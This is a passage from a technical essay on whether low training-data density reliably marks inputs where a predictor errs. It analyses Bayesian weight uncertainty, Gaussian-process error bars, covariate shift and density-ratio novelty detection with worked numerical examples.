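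Their approach is Bayesian. Before seeing any data, the modeller assigns a probability to every setting of the predictor's weights, called the prior. The training data make some settings more probable and others less so. If the settings that remain plausible give different outputs at $x$, the predictor is uncertain there. Williams and colleagues call this weight uncertainty, and it corresponds to what earlier sections called estimation uncertainty. The variance of a new outcome at $x$ is the sum of two parts:

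$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}(x)=\sigma_w^2(x)+\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma_w^2(x)$ comes from weight uncertainty and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, taken here to be the same everywhere.

Most of their analysis concerns models that add up fixed basis functions, $f(x)=\sum_j w_j\phi_j(x)$, and learn only the weights $w_j$. For these models the weight uncertainty has an exact formula,

$$\sigma_w^2(x)=\phi(x)^{\top}A^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad A=A_0+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^{\top},$$

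where $\phi(x)$ lists the values of the basis functions at $x$ and $A_0$ comes from the prior. The training outcomes do not appear in it. Once the prior and the noise level are fixed, the weight uncertainty depends only on where the training inputs lie. This is probably the best theoretical reason to hope that a detector fitted without labels could track a predictor's uncertainty. It also means that, for a given noise level, the error bars are equally narrow whether the model fits the outcomes well or badly.

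To see how location matters, start with no data and add a single training point at $x_1$. Let $C(x,x')$ be the prior covariance between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$, which is large if the prior implies that the two outputs are similar. The weight uncertainty becomes

$$\sigma_w^2(x)=C(x,x)-\frac{C(x,x_1)^2}{C(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}.$$

At the training point, this equals $\sigma^2\,r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the ratio of the prior variance to the noise variance. Since $r/(1+r)$ is always below 1, the weight uncertainty after one observation is below the noise variance, and the total variance is below $2\sigma^2$. The table shows the effect at other distances when the prior variance is 100 times the noise variance and the covariance falls off as $e^{-d^2/2}$ with distance $d$.

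| Distance from the training point | Weight uncertainty (multiples of the noise variance) | Total standard deviation (multiples of the noise level) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 22.9 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 63.6 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 98.2 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 100.0 | 10.0 |

The training point loses nearly all its influence within about two units. The prior covariance sets this distance, which therefore reflects how smooth the modeller expects the function to be.

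Williams and colleagues also prove that adding training points never raises the variance at any input, a result that appears in Qazaz's thesis, *Bayesian error bars for regression* (1996), too. The values in the table are therefore upper limits, however many training points are added. Averaged over the training inputs, the weight uncertainty is at most $\sigma^2m/N$ for a model with $m$ weights and $N$ training points. With 17 weights and 1,000 points, that is 1.7% of the noise variance.

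### Counting the training points in a bin

The connection with density is simplest when the basis functions are bins that do not overlap. Each bin then has its own weight, and a training point affects only the bin it falls in. If bin $i$ has height $h_i$ and contains $n_i$ training inputs, the matrix $A$ is diagonal and easy to invert. For any $x$ in that bin,

$$\sigma_w^2(x)=\frac{h_i^2}{\alpha+n_ih_i^2/\sigma^2}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\sigma^2}{n_i}\quad\text{as }\alpha\to 0,$$

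where $\alpha$ is the strength of the prior. This is a familiar result. With a negligible prior, the prediction for a bin is the average of the outcomes in it, and the variance of an average of $n_i$ independent outcomes is the noise variance divided by $n_i$.

A histogram estimates the density in the bin as the share of inputs that fall there, divided by the bin's volume $v_i$, so $\hat p(x)=n_i/(Nv_i)$. Substituting this for $n_i$ gives

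$$\sigma_w^2(x)=\frac{\sigma^2}{N\,\hat p(x)\,v_i}.$$

For bins of equal size, weight uncertainty is thus inversely proportional to the estimated density. The next table shows the effect on predictions. The standard error, the square root of $\sigma_w^2$, is the typical error in the fitted value, and the last column combines it with the noise.

| Training points in the bin | Standard error (multiples of the noise level) | Total standard deviation (multiples of the noise level) |
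|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.005 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 1.020 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.118 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.414 |

Going from 100 points to 4 in a bin cuts the density by a factor of 25 and makes the standard error five times larger, but it raises the total standard deviation by only about 11%. That difference would hardly be noticeable when comparing predictions with actual outcomes. The uncertainty grows much more when the bin is empty, because only the prior then limits it. If the prior variance is 100 times the noise variance, as before, the total standard deviation in an empty bin is about 10 times the noise level. In this model, therefore, the assumption is well founded for regions with no data but has little practical effect in regions that just have less data than elsewhere.

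The reliability of a prediction also depends on the number of training inputs, which a threshold on density alone does not take into account. In the standard normal example, the detector flags an input at $x=2$, where the density is 0.054. A bin of width 0.1 there contains about 54 inputs out of 10,000, or 5,400 out of a million. The larger training set reduces the standard error from 14% of the noise level to 1.4%, but the density stays the same, so the detector still flags the input.

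### From bins to smooth models

In most models a training point influences predictions over a wider area, and there are no separate bins to count. Williams and colleagues handle this by writing the prediction at $x$ as a weighted sum of the training outcomes. They describe the weights by an effective kernel $K(x;z)$, which gives the influence on the prediction at $x$ of outcomes observed at $z$. When the data outweigh the prior,

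$$\sigma_w^2(x)=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\int\frac{K(x;z)^2}{p(z)}\,dz.$$

If the kernel is a narrow peak around $x$, the density hardly changes across it, so we can replace $p(z)$ by $p(x)$ and take it outside the integral:

$$\sigma_w^2(x)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{N\,p(x)\,V(x)},\qquad \frac{1}{V(x)}=\int K(x;z)^2\,dz.$$

$V(x)$ is the volume of the neighbourhood whose outcomes determine the prediction, and $N\,p(x)\,V(x)$ is roughly the number of training points in it. For a bin, $V$ is the bin's volume. For a Gaussian kernel in one dimension with standard deviation $s$, it is $2\sqrt{\pi}\,s$, or about $3.5s$. Suppose $s=0.1$ and there are 1,000 training points. Where the density is 0.4, a prediction uses about 142 points and its standard error is 8% of the noise level. Where the density is 0.04, it uses about 14 points and its standard error is 27% of the noise level.

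Weight uncertainty is inversely proportional to density only if $V(x)$ is roughly constant. To check this, Williams and colleagues drew one-dimensional inputs from a mixture of two Gaussians. They fitted three models, each with a constant and 16 basis functions (Gaussian, sigmoid or polynomial), to 1,000 points. They also trained a small neural network with two hidden units on 200 points from a sine curve with added noise. For all four models, a plot of $1/\sigma_w^2(x)$ closely resembled the density. For the Gaussian basis functions, $1/V(x)$ was roughly constant where data were plentiful.

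The match is weaker elsewhere because of the shape of the effective kernels. At two dense locations, $x=-2$ and $x=1$, the kernel for the Gaussian basis functions had a single narrow peak. In the gap between the two groups and at the right-hand edge, where data were sparse, it was wide and oscillating. For one of these sparse locations, the largest weights were on outcomes in the dense regions, some distance from the input.

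Williams and colleagues found similar results in other experiments with one and two inputs. These results are good evidence that the approximation describes the computed error bars of small models. They do not show whether the models' actual errors follow the density, because the experiments compared the density with $\sigma_w^2(x)$ rather than with those errors.

### Where the approximation breaks down

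Williams and colleagues caution that the proportionality holds at best where data are dense, and there weight uncertainty hardly matters because the noise is much larger. The formula is less accurate in sparse regions, where weight uncertainty may dominate, because the prior matters more and the kernels are too wide for the approximation.

They leave out misspecification, noting only that it would add a third component to the variance. This component can be much larger than the other two. Suppose we fit the straight line from the earlier example to a million standard normal inputs, with the true relation still $y=x^2$. At $x=3$, the standard error is about 0.3% of the estimated noise level, but the line is off by 8. More data would shrink the standard error without bringing the line closer to the curve.

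Error bars can also be too narrow when a model assumes the same noise everywhere. Suppose a training set has many points in one region and a single point far away. The dense region then almost entirely determines the estimated noise level. The isolated point narrows the error bar around it, although one observation cannot show how noisy that region is. If the noise estimate is 0.1, the total standard deviation near the isolated point is less than 0.14, even if outcomes there vary by 1.

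Bishop and Qazaz, in *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise*, let the noise level vary with the input. But the usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, underestimates noise, because the fitted curve follows some of the random variation in the outcomes and makes the remaining variation look too small. In the extreme case, the curve passes exactly through a data point and the estimated noise there falls to zero, so an isolated point could have an even narrower error bar than before.

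Their remedy is to average over plausible regression curves when estimating the noise. They simulated 100 datasets of ten points each, fitted a model to each dataset and tested it on the other 99. The average log-likelihood of the test outcomes, which is higher when a model gives them more probability, was −1.38 with averaging. With maximum likelihood it was −17.1, even after they left out the most extreme failures. Ten points make this a demanding test for maximum likelihood, but a sparse region of a large dataset may contain no more.

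### Gaussian processes and the choice of kernel

Gaussian processes offer another way to see what happens far from the data. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The modeller specifies it mainly by choosing a kernel, or covariance function, $k(x,x')$, which plays the role of $C(x,x')$ above. (The effective kernel $K(x;z)$ is a different function.) Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Regression*, a chapter of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, give the variance of the function at a new input:

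$$\sigma_f^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_*.$$

The vector $k_*$ lists the covariances between $x$ and each training input, the matrix $K$ contains those among the training inputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula starts with the prior variance and subtracts the reduction due to the training data. With one training point, it reduces to the formula in the earlier example. Neither formula involves the training outcomes.

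Their standard example of a kernel is the squared exponential, $e^{-|x-x'|^2/2}$, which is close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and falls towards zero with distance. Far from all the training inputs, every entry of $k_*$ is close to zero, so almost nothing is subtracted from the prior variance. This supports the assumption that predictions are uncertain where there are no data, although the uncertainty levels off as the density approaches zero. Beyond a certain distance, one input can have a far lower density than another without its prediction being noticeably more uncertain.

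How quickly the variance returns depends on the kernel's length-scale, roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably. In the one-point example, the length-scale was 1, and the weight uncertainty two units away was 98% of its prior value. With a length-scale of 5, it would be 16%. The two cases have the same inputs and differ only in how smooth the modeller expects the function to be. A density model fitted to the inputs contains no information about that smoothness, which is one motive for measuring density in a network's own feature space.

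Other kernels give different patterns. Rasmussen and Williams note that, for a linear model, uncertainty grows with the size of the input. For a straight line fitted to 100 standard normal inputs, with a negligible prior, the weight uncertainty is about $\sigma^2(1+x^2)/100$, so it is 37 times higher at $x=6$ than at the centre, while the input density is 66 million times lower. Uncertainty can even be lower where data are sparse. In the earlier example of two groups of inputs around −3 and 3, the line's weight uncertainty is lowest at zero, in the almost empty gap, where it is about half as large as at the centre of either group.

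Some models' error bars even become narrower away from the data. *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation* (Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela, 2005) analyses a regression model that keeps only a few basis functions, usually Gaussian bumps centred on training inputs. Far from every bump, the basis functions are close to zero, so no plausible setting of the weights can change the output much. The variance still returns to its prior value there, but that value is almost zero apart from the noise, so the error bars are narrowest where the model has no data.

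Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela corrected this by adding an extra bump centred on each test input. On a dataset of Boston house prices, the correction reduced the negative log density of the test outcomes, for which lower values are better, from 0.469 to 0.408. Squared error showed no statistically significant change, so the improvement came mainly from better error bars. A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel scored 0.219, partly because its predictions were also more accurate.

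These problems also affect attempts to use the relationship in deep learning. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite the inverse relation without restricting it to dense regions. They also apply it to the standard error $\sigma_w$ instead of its square, $\sigma_w^2$. If the density falls by a factor of 100, the standard error grows by a factor of 10 under the original result, but by a factor of 100 under their version.

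Sedlmeier and colleagues use the relation in the opposite direction, taking high uncertainty as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution (OOD). They trained a program to cross a 12-by-4 grid from left to right, using a network to estimate the value of each move. They then swapped the start and goal sides to create situations absent from training. Two methods estimated uncertainty from a set of network outputs that had learned from different random subsets of the data. Both gave higher uncertainty in the swapped version throughout training, and adding a fixed random network to represent a prior widened the gap. Two other methods used dropout, switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much its output varied. These sometimes gave lower uncertainty for unfamiliar situations than for familiar ones. The environment was very simple, and they did not measure how wrong the network's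 value estimates were in either version.

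## Why low density need not mean a wrong prediction

The inverse relation between density and weight uncertainty covers only one source of error. To see the others, imagine training the same kind of predictor many times, each time on a fresh training set of the same size, and comparing its outputs at one input $x$ with fresh outcomes there. The average squared error has three parts:

$$E\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big]=\mathrm{var}(y\mid x)+\big(\bar f(x)-\bar y(x)\big)^2+\mathrm{var}\big(\hat f(x)\big).$$

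Here $\bar y(x)$ is again the mean outcome at $x$, and $\bar f(x)$ is the average of the predictions $\hat f(x)$ over the training sets. The first term is the noise. The second is the square of the bias, which is the difference between $\bar f(x)$ and $\bar y(x)$. Misspecification and overly heavy smoothing by the fitting method both cause bias. The third term, estimation variance, measures how much the prediction varies between training sets and corresponds to the weight uncertainty in the Bayesian analysis.

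The density at $x$ does not determine any of these terms. Noise is a property of the outcomes, and bias depends on how the true relation compares with what the predictor can express. Estimation variance does depend on the training inputs, but not necessarily on how many of them lie near $x$. For a straight line, the formula given earlier, $\sigma^2(1+x^2)/N$, holds for any input distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Both the standard normal distribution and the uniform distribution between −1.73 and 1.73 meet this condition. At $x=2$ the normal density is 0.054 and the uniform density is zero, but the estimation variance is the same for both.

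A classifier can pick the right class even when its probability estimate is far off. If the true probability of a class is 0.99 and the classifier estimates 0.7, it still picks that class.

### A straight line far from its data

Suppose the true relation is $y=x$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and we fit a straight line to 1,000 standard normal inputs. By the same formula, the standard error of the fit rises only from about 0.003 at $x=0$ to 0.019 at $x=6$, where the density is 66 million times lower. With the noise included, the typical prediction error rises from 0.100 to 0.102. Any reasonable density threshold would flag the input at $x=6$, and an operator who acted on the flag would discard a prediction almost as accurate as those at the centre.

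Now bend the true relation slightly, to $y=x+0.02x^2$. The best straight line is $x+0.02$. Between −2 and 2 it is off by at most 0.06, which is less than the noise, but at $x=6$ it is off by 0.70. As with the line fitted to $y=x^2$ earlier, more data would not reduce the miss. An analyst who suspected a curve could add a squared term, and 1,000 points are enough to estimate its coefficient to within about 0.002. The extra term removes the bias but makes the fit less certain far from the data:

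| Fitted family | Standard error at $x=0$ | Standard error at $x=6$ | Bias at $x=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.003 | 0.02 | −0.70 |
| Quadratic | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Cubic | 0.004 | 0.27 | 0 |

The inputs, and therefore the density, are the same in every row, but the prediction at 6 can be anything from excellent to badly wrong, depending on the true relation and the family of functions the analyst chose.

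### Well-specified models and covariate shift

Statisticians have studied this dependence as a problem of covariate shift. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, considered how to fit a model when later inputs will have a different density from the training inputs. Each training example can be weighted by $p_{\text{new}}(x)/p(x)$, the ratio of the later density to the training density. Shimodaira showed that in large samples this weighting is best if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true relation. If the model is well specified, it is best to weight all examples equally, as ordinary maximum likelihood does.

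In a well-specified model, some setting $\theta^*$ gives the true distribution of outcomes at every $x$. Tian (2024) shows in *Lecture 3* that $\theta^*$ is best on average for any distribution of inputs, because no other setting has a higher expected log-likelihood at any single input. The expected log-likelihood of $\theta^*$ minus that of another setting is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. A misspecified model has no such setting, so the best compromise depends on where the inputs fall, as in the earlier example of fitting a line to $y=x^2$.

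Shimodaira's result for well-specified models applied only to large samples and compared maximum likelihood only with other weightings. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, removed both restrictions for a broad class of parametric models. They proved that, given enough data, the excess loss on the new inputs is at most of order

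$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

up to a logarithmic factor, and that no other method can do better by more than a constant factor. $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ are the Fisher information matrices of the training and new distributions, which measure how much an example from each would reveal about the parameters. For the straight line, the trace is 2 if the inputs do not change and 38 if their centre moves from 0 to 6. The ratio of the two input densities has no upper limit, yet the excess error grows only 19-fold, and with 1,000 training points it is still less than 4% of the noise variance.

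*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine-learning systems, sets two goals for a system facing a new distribution: it should often perform well, and it should know when it is performing badly. If the model family is well specified, meaning that it contains the true relation between inputs and outputs, a single model is best under both the training and new distributions, and the developer need only allow for the variance from limited data. In practice, according to the agenda, models are often misspecified, and more expressive families may not completely solve the problem. Even if the family contains every computer program, a finite dataset only allows learning among programs up to some length, and the true relation may need a longer one.

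Ge and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. Such models may have little bias, but expressive models can have much more estimation variance, as the table of polynomial fits shows. Ge and colleagues' main theorem also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, which is not generally true of large neural networks.

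Reweighting does not fix a misspecified model if the shift is large. If the centre of the inputs moves from 0 to 6, as above, the weight is $e^{6x-18}$, so a training input at 3 counts 20 times as much as one at 2.5, and the fit depends almost entirely on the few largest inputs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that the variance of such estimates is very large, or infinite, unless the two distributions are close.

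However, misspecification can concentrate errors where data are sparse. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) proves that even if the best available predictor is off by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, least squares can choose one whose squared error on new inputs is about $C\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ is the largest ratio of new to training density. The proof uses two candidate predictors. For example, one could be off by 0.1 everywhere, and the other exactly right on 96% of the training inputs but off by just under 0.5 on the remaining 4%. The second has a slightly lower average squared error, so least squares chooses it even with unlimited data. If all new inputs come from that 4%, its squared error is about 0.25, compared with 0.01 for the first.

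This supports the worry about low density, but it is a worst case, and the fitting method affects the outcome. Amortila and colleagues propose a method that compares candidates only on inputs where their predictions differ substantially. Here, those inputs are the neglected 4%, where the first candidate is clearly better, so the method chooses it. Both methods use the same training inputs, but one predictor's squared error in the sparse region is 25 times the other's.

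### Novelty that does not affect the prediction

An input can be rare because of a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose inputs have two independent standard normal features and the outcome depends only on the first. Relative to the centre, the input $(0,6)$ is as rare as $x=6$ was in the straight-line example. A predictor that uses only the first feature gives the same output at $(0,6)$ as at $(0,0)$, with the same error. A predictor that uses both features has a small error in its coefficient for the second, which is multiplied by 6 at $(0,6)$. With 1,000 training points and noise of 0.1, the standard error of its prediction is 0.019 there, compared with 0.003 at $(0,0)$.

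A predictor can also ignore a feature that does matter. If the outcome is the sum of the two features and the predictor uses only the first, its output at $(0,6)$ is off by 6, so a flag there would be justified. The detector cannot tell this case from the harmless one, because the inputs are the same in both.

Many changes to an image leave its correct label unchanged. Li and colleagues mention the change from handwritten to typed characters and from photographs to cartoons. The changed images may look nothing like the training set, and whether a classifier labels them correctly depends on whether it relies on the shape of the letter or the texture of the ink.

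Irrelevant features can also hide novelty in a relevant one. Suppose there is one relevant feature and 100 irrelevant ones, all independent and standard normal, and the detector flags the 5% of inputs with the lowest density. A detector that used only the relevant feature would flag every input where that feature equals 4, but one that uses all 101 flags only about a quarter of them, because the density then depends mostly on ordinary variation in the other 100.

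### Points outside the convex hull

Some writers call a prediction interpolation if the input lies inside the convex hull of the training set, which is the smallest convex region that contains all its points, and extrapolation if it lies outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions almost every new input lies outside. They cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly over a ball in $d$ dimensions, the training set must contain more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ points before new ones fall inside its hull. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion. So many are needed because the volume of high-dimensional objects is concentrated near their boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outer 5% of the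 radius accounts for 99.4% of the volume.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in the internal features of a trained image network. When they used ten randomly chosen features, 90% to 95% of test images from three standard datasets lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30 features, 0% to 14% did. They conclude that extrapolation in this sense does not indicate how well a model generalises, since networks perform very well on such data.

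That is a good argument against relying on the hull, but it has little bearing on density. The test images in these experiments come from the same distribution as the training images, so a density detector set to flag 5% of ordinary inputs would accept about 95% of them, even if nearly all lie outside the hull. A point can also lie inside the hull where the density is almost zero, as in the gap between the two groups of inputs around −3 and 3 in an earlier example. The result therefore does not show that networks predict well where density is low. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that all test images fall outside the hull, but calls the extent of extrapolation "significant yet limited".

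Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the conclusion that networks extrapolate. He trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and natural images, then used a second network to compress the 128 values in the last hidden layer. Eight dimensions, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in this compressed space most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training data. Whether an input is inside the hull therefore depends on the coordinates, as density does. He also found that test images closer to training examples were more likely to be classified correctly, and that this closeness tracked accuracy better than hull membership did. This is evidence for the assumption behind novelty detection, but the distances were measured in the networks' own representations,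 and a density model of the raw images does not measure those distances.

### Errors where data are plentiful

A safeguard based on density also misses errors on common inputs. Suppose two equally common classes have standard deviation 1 and are centred at −1 and +1. The best classifier picks the class with the nearer centre, and its chance of error at $x$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2|x|}}.$$

At $x=0$, where the density is highest, the classifier is wrong half the time. At $x=4$, the density is about 109 times lower and the classifier is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

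In this example, withholding the predictions that the detector flags makes the system worse. The classifier errs on 15.9% of all inputs. A detector that flags the 5% of inputs with the lowest density flags those beyond ±2.65, where the error rate is about 0.3%. Withholding these predictions raises the error rate on the rest to 16.7%, while withholding the 5% closest to zero instead would lower it to 14.2%. Li and colleagues make a related point about methods that look for uncertain predictions. They note that inputs from the training distribution can be inherently ambiguous, so an uncertain label does not mean that the input came from outside that distribution.

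Bias can also be large where data are dense. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) illustrates this with a sine curve, where the uncertainty is noticeable at the peaks and troughs even though the training data are fairly dense there. This happens because the curve bends sharply at those points. If the inputs are evenly spread, a predictor that averages the outcomes within one unit of $x$ gives about 0.84 at a peak, where the right answer is 1. The same predictor is correct where the curve crosses zero, although the density is the same there.

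The detector also does not detect mistakes in the labels. If annotators record the wrong class for 10% of the examples at random, the best classifier in the two-class example is unchanged, but at $x=4$ it disagrees with the recorded label about 10% of the time. If they consistently mislabel one common kind of input, the predictor learns their mistake, and more examples of that kind reinforce it.

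The relation between input and outcome can also change after training. Suppose the class at −1 is healthy patients and the class at +1 is sick ones, and the illness becomes rarer, so that 90% of patients are healthy. At $x=0.5$ the classifier still predicts "sick", but that prediction is now wrong 77% of the time, up from 27%. The detector still flags 5% of patients, because healthy and sick patients are equally likely to fall beyond ±2.65. Comparing the whole distribution of new inputs with the old one would at least reveal that something had changed. But even this comparison fails if, for instance, a new treatment alters the outcomes of the same kinds of patient, because the input density then stays the same. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls the assumption that the relation has not changed "untestable", because the new outcomes are unobserved, and warns that it could lead to silent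 failures.

### The case for treating a flag as missing evidence

A defender of density-based flags can accept these examples and still argue that the flags are useful. On this view, a flag means that the training data provide no evidence about the prediction, which may still be right. The straight line happens to be correct at $x=6$, but nobody could have established this from the data.

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) explain in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* that the distribution of the data determines the relation between input and outcome only on the support of the inputs, roughly the region where they can occur. Any conclusion outside that region requires additional assumptions. One of their examples is using a drug trial in adults to draw conclusions about infants.

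Standard normal inputs can occur anywhere, so an infinite dataset would reveal the relation everywhere. With only 1,000 points, though, regions far from the mean are in practice much like regions with no support. Suppose the true relation is $y=x$ up to 4 and then levels off. The chance that any of the 1,000 inputs exceeds 4 is only 3%, so the training set would almost certainly look the same as if the relation had stayed straight. At $x=6$ the fitted line would be off by 2. Held-out data from the same source would not help detect this error, since only about one input in a billion exceeds 6.

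This argument is sound, but it supports a weaker claim than the one usually made for the method. A lack of supporting data does not imply that a prediction is probably wrong, and the argument does not provide an error rate for users who need one.

The argument that predictions are unreliable where training data are sparse also applies to few of the ordinary inputs the detector flags. With a threshold of ±1.96 standard deviations, about 95% of those inputs lie between 1.96 and 3 standard deviations from the centre, where a training set of 1,000 contains about 47 examples. There is some evidence in that region, though not much, and a developer can check predictions there against held-out outcomes. The argument is much stronger for an input 6 standard deviations from the centre.

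The absence of a novelty flag also does not show that the evidence is adequate. The predictor may have thousands of training examples near an input, all collected before the relation between inputs and outputs changed.

### Assumptions that would justify trusting a prediction

Pfister and Bühlmann sort the assumptions that make extrapolation possible into three groups. Parametric assumptions fix the form of the relation everywhere, for example as a straight line. Functional constraints require a property such as smoothness, monotonicity or periodicity to hold outside the data too. Mechanistic assumptions rely on knowledge of how the outcome arises, often expressed as a physical law or a causal model.

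Their own proposal is a functional constraint. It assumes that the slope of the relation is never more extreme outside the observed region than inside it. (A variant applies the same condition to higher derivatives.) If $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest observed slopes, then for any $x$ to the right of the observed region,

$$\max_{x_0}\big[f(x_0)+s_{\min}(x-x_0)\big]\;\le\; f(x)\;\le\;\min_{x_0}\big[f(x_0)+s_{\max}(x-x_0)\big],$$

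where $x_0$ ranges over the observed inputs. The table shows these bounds at $x=6$ when we know the relation exactly between −2 and 2.

| True relation | Bounds at $x=6$ | True value at $x=6$ |
|---|---|---|
| $y=x$ | exactly 6 | 6 |
| $y=x+0.02x^2$ | 5.76 to 6.40 | 6.72 |
| $y=\sin x$ | −0.76 to 4.91 | −0.28 |
| $y=x$ up to 4, then level | exactly 6 | 4 |

In the second row, the bounds miss the true value because the curve keeps getting steeper outside the observed region. If we make the assumption about the second derivative instead, the bounds narrow to exactly 6.72. In the last row, the bounds are as tight as in the first row, but they are wrong, and nothing in the observed region distinguishes the two cases.

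All four rows have the same observed inputs, but the width of the bounds ranges from zero to more than 5. How much the data reveal about a distant input therefore depends on the observed outcomes as well as the inputs. Pfister and Bühlmann use such bounds to derive a score for the degree of extrapolation. Unlike a density model, this score uses the outcomes, so it comes closer to measuring missing evidence.

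Trusting a prediction also requires the relation between input and outcome to stay the same in the new setting, at least in the respects that matter for the prediction. If the input is unusual in a feature believed to be irrelevant, that feature must be irrelevant in the new setting too. These assumptions need not describe the whole distribution. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a linear relation whose noise averages zero at every input. The training distribution then determines the coefficients, which minimise squared error under any other distribution of inputs, whatever the shape of the noise.

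Developers can test some of these assumptions by extrapolating within the data they have. In the straight-line example, they could fit the line to inputs below 1.5 and test it on the 67 or so above. If the line predicts these well, that supports extending it from 1.5 to about 3, but only weakly supports a prediction at 6, because a relation that levels off at 4 would pass the same test.

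## Why low density may not mark unfamiliar inputs

Even if a predictor errs on unfamiliar inputs, a density-based safeguard works only if those inputs have lower density than familiar ones. In the earlier example, with training inputs centred at 0 and foreign ones at 2, some foreign inputs had higher density than some training inputs, even under the exact training density. Statistical theory shows that this problem is general, and experiments show that deep generative models can almost completely reverse the ranking.

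### The best detector compares two densities

A detector can raise a false alarm on a familiar input or miss a novel one. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, identifies the detector that misses the fewest novel inputs at a given false-alarm rate. If familiar inputs have density $p(x)$ and novel ones have density $q(x)$, it flags $x$ when

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}>c,$$

where the constant $c$ fixes the false-alarm rate.

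Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection: Unlabeled data definitely help*, use the lemma to confirm that a density threshold is optimal under the earlier assumption that novel inputs are spread evenly over the space. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reach the same conclusion. If novel inputs follow some other distribution, a density threshold can perform arbitrarily badly.

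In the two-curve example, the best detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% flags everything above 1.645 and catches 64% of the novel inputs, compared with 52% for the density threshold. The density threshold performs much worse when novel inputs lie where familiar ones are common, as with a faulty sensor whose readings stay close to the average. If the novel inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, it catches about one in 11,000 of them, whereas flagging 5% of inputs at random would catch one in 20.

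### Learning about novel inputs from unlabelled data

Scott and Blanchard's remedy uses data that an operator may already have. A deployed system receives a stream of inputs that nobody has sorted into familiar and novel. If a share $\pi$ of them is novel, the stream has density $(1-\pi)p(x)+\pi q(x)$, and dividing by $p(x)$ gives

$$\frac{p_{\text{stream}}(x)}{p(x)}=(1-\pi)+\pi\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

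This ratio increases with $q(x)/p(x)$, so it ranks inputs in the same order, and a threshold on it gives the optimal detector. The developer does not need to know $\pi$ or $q(x)$. The developer only needs to train a classifier to tell the stream from the training inputs, while limiting the share of training inputs that it assigns to the stream.

With $\pi=0.1$ in the two-curve example, the ratio is 0.90 at $x=-3$, 0.91 at 0, 1.64 at 2 and 6.36 at 3. A density threshold would flag the input at −3, but this method ranks it as the least novel of the four.

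Scott and Blanchard tested the idea on standard two-class datasets, treating one class as familiar and the other as novel. Both their method and the density threshold used kernel density estimates. On the banana dataset, where the classes are well separated, the unlabelled data raised the AUROC only from 0.917 to 0.933. On the splice dataset, where the classes overlap considerably, the density threshold scored 0.425, which is worse than chance, and their method scored 0.946. On the waveform dataset, the score rose from 0.824 to 0.893 even though only 10% of the unlabelled inputs were novel.

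The method becomes less reliable as novel inputs become rarer. In Scott and Blanchard's guarantee, the classifier's excess error is multiplied by $1/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of the stream that is novel. If 1% of the stream is novel, an excess error of one percentage point could mean missing every novel input. If none of it is novel, the two distributions the classifier is trained to separate are identical, so its output is arbitrary. To guard against this, Scott and Blanchard suggest adding a small number of uniformly distributed artificial inputs to the stream. If there are no real novelties, the classifier then learns to detect the artificial ones, which amounts to applying an ordinary density threshold.

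The same comparison gives a lower bound on the share of novel inputs. If a detector flags 5% of ordinary inputs but 14% of the stream, then, leaving sampling error aside, at least $(0.14-0.05)/0.95$, or about 9.5%, of the stream must be novel. The comparison works even if each novel input looks ordinary, because a large number of them makes some region of the stream denser than ordinary inputs alone would. However, a safeguard also has to handle kinds of novelty that have not yet arrived, which the unlabelled data cannot reveal.

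### Changing the coordinates

Whether inputs are evenly spread depends on the coordinates, and so does their ranking by density, as the earlier switch from $x$ to $e^x$ showed. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how far such changes can go. An invertible change of coordinates $z=f(x)$ keeps all the information in the input but changes its density to

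$$p_Z(f(x))=\frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

The density falls where $f$ stretches the space and rises where $f$ compresses it.

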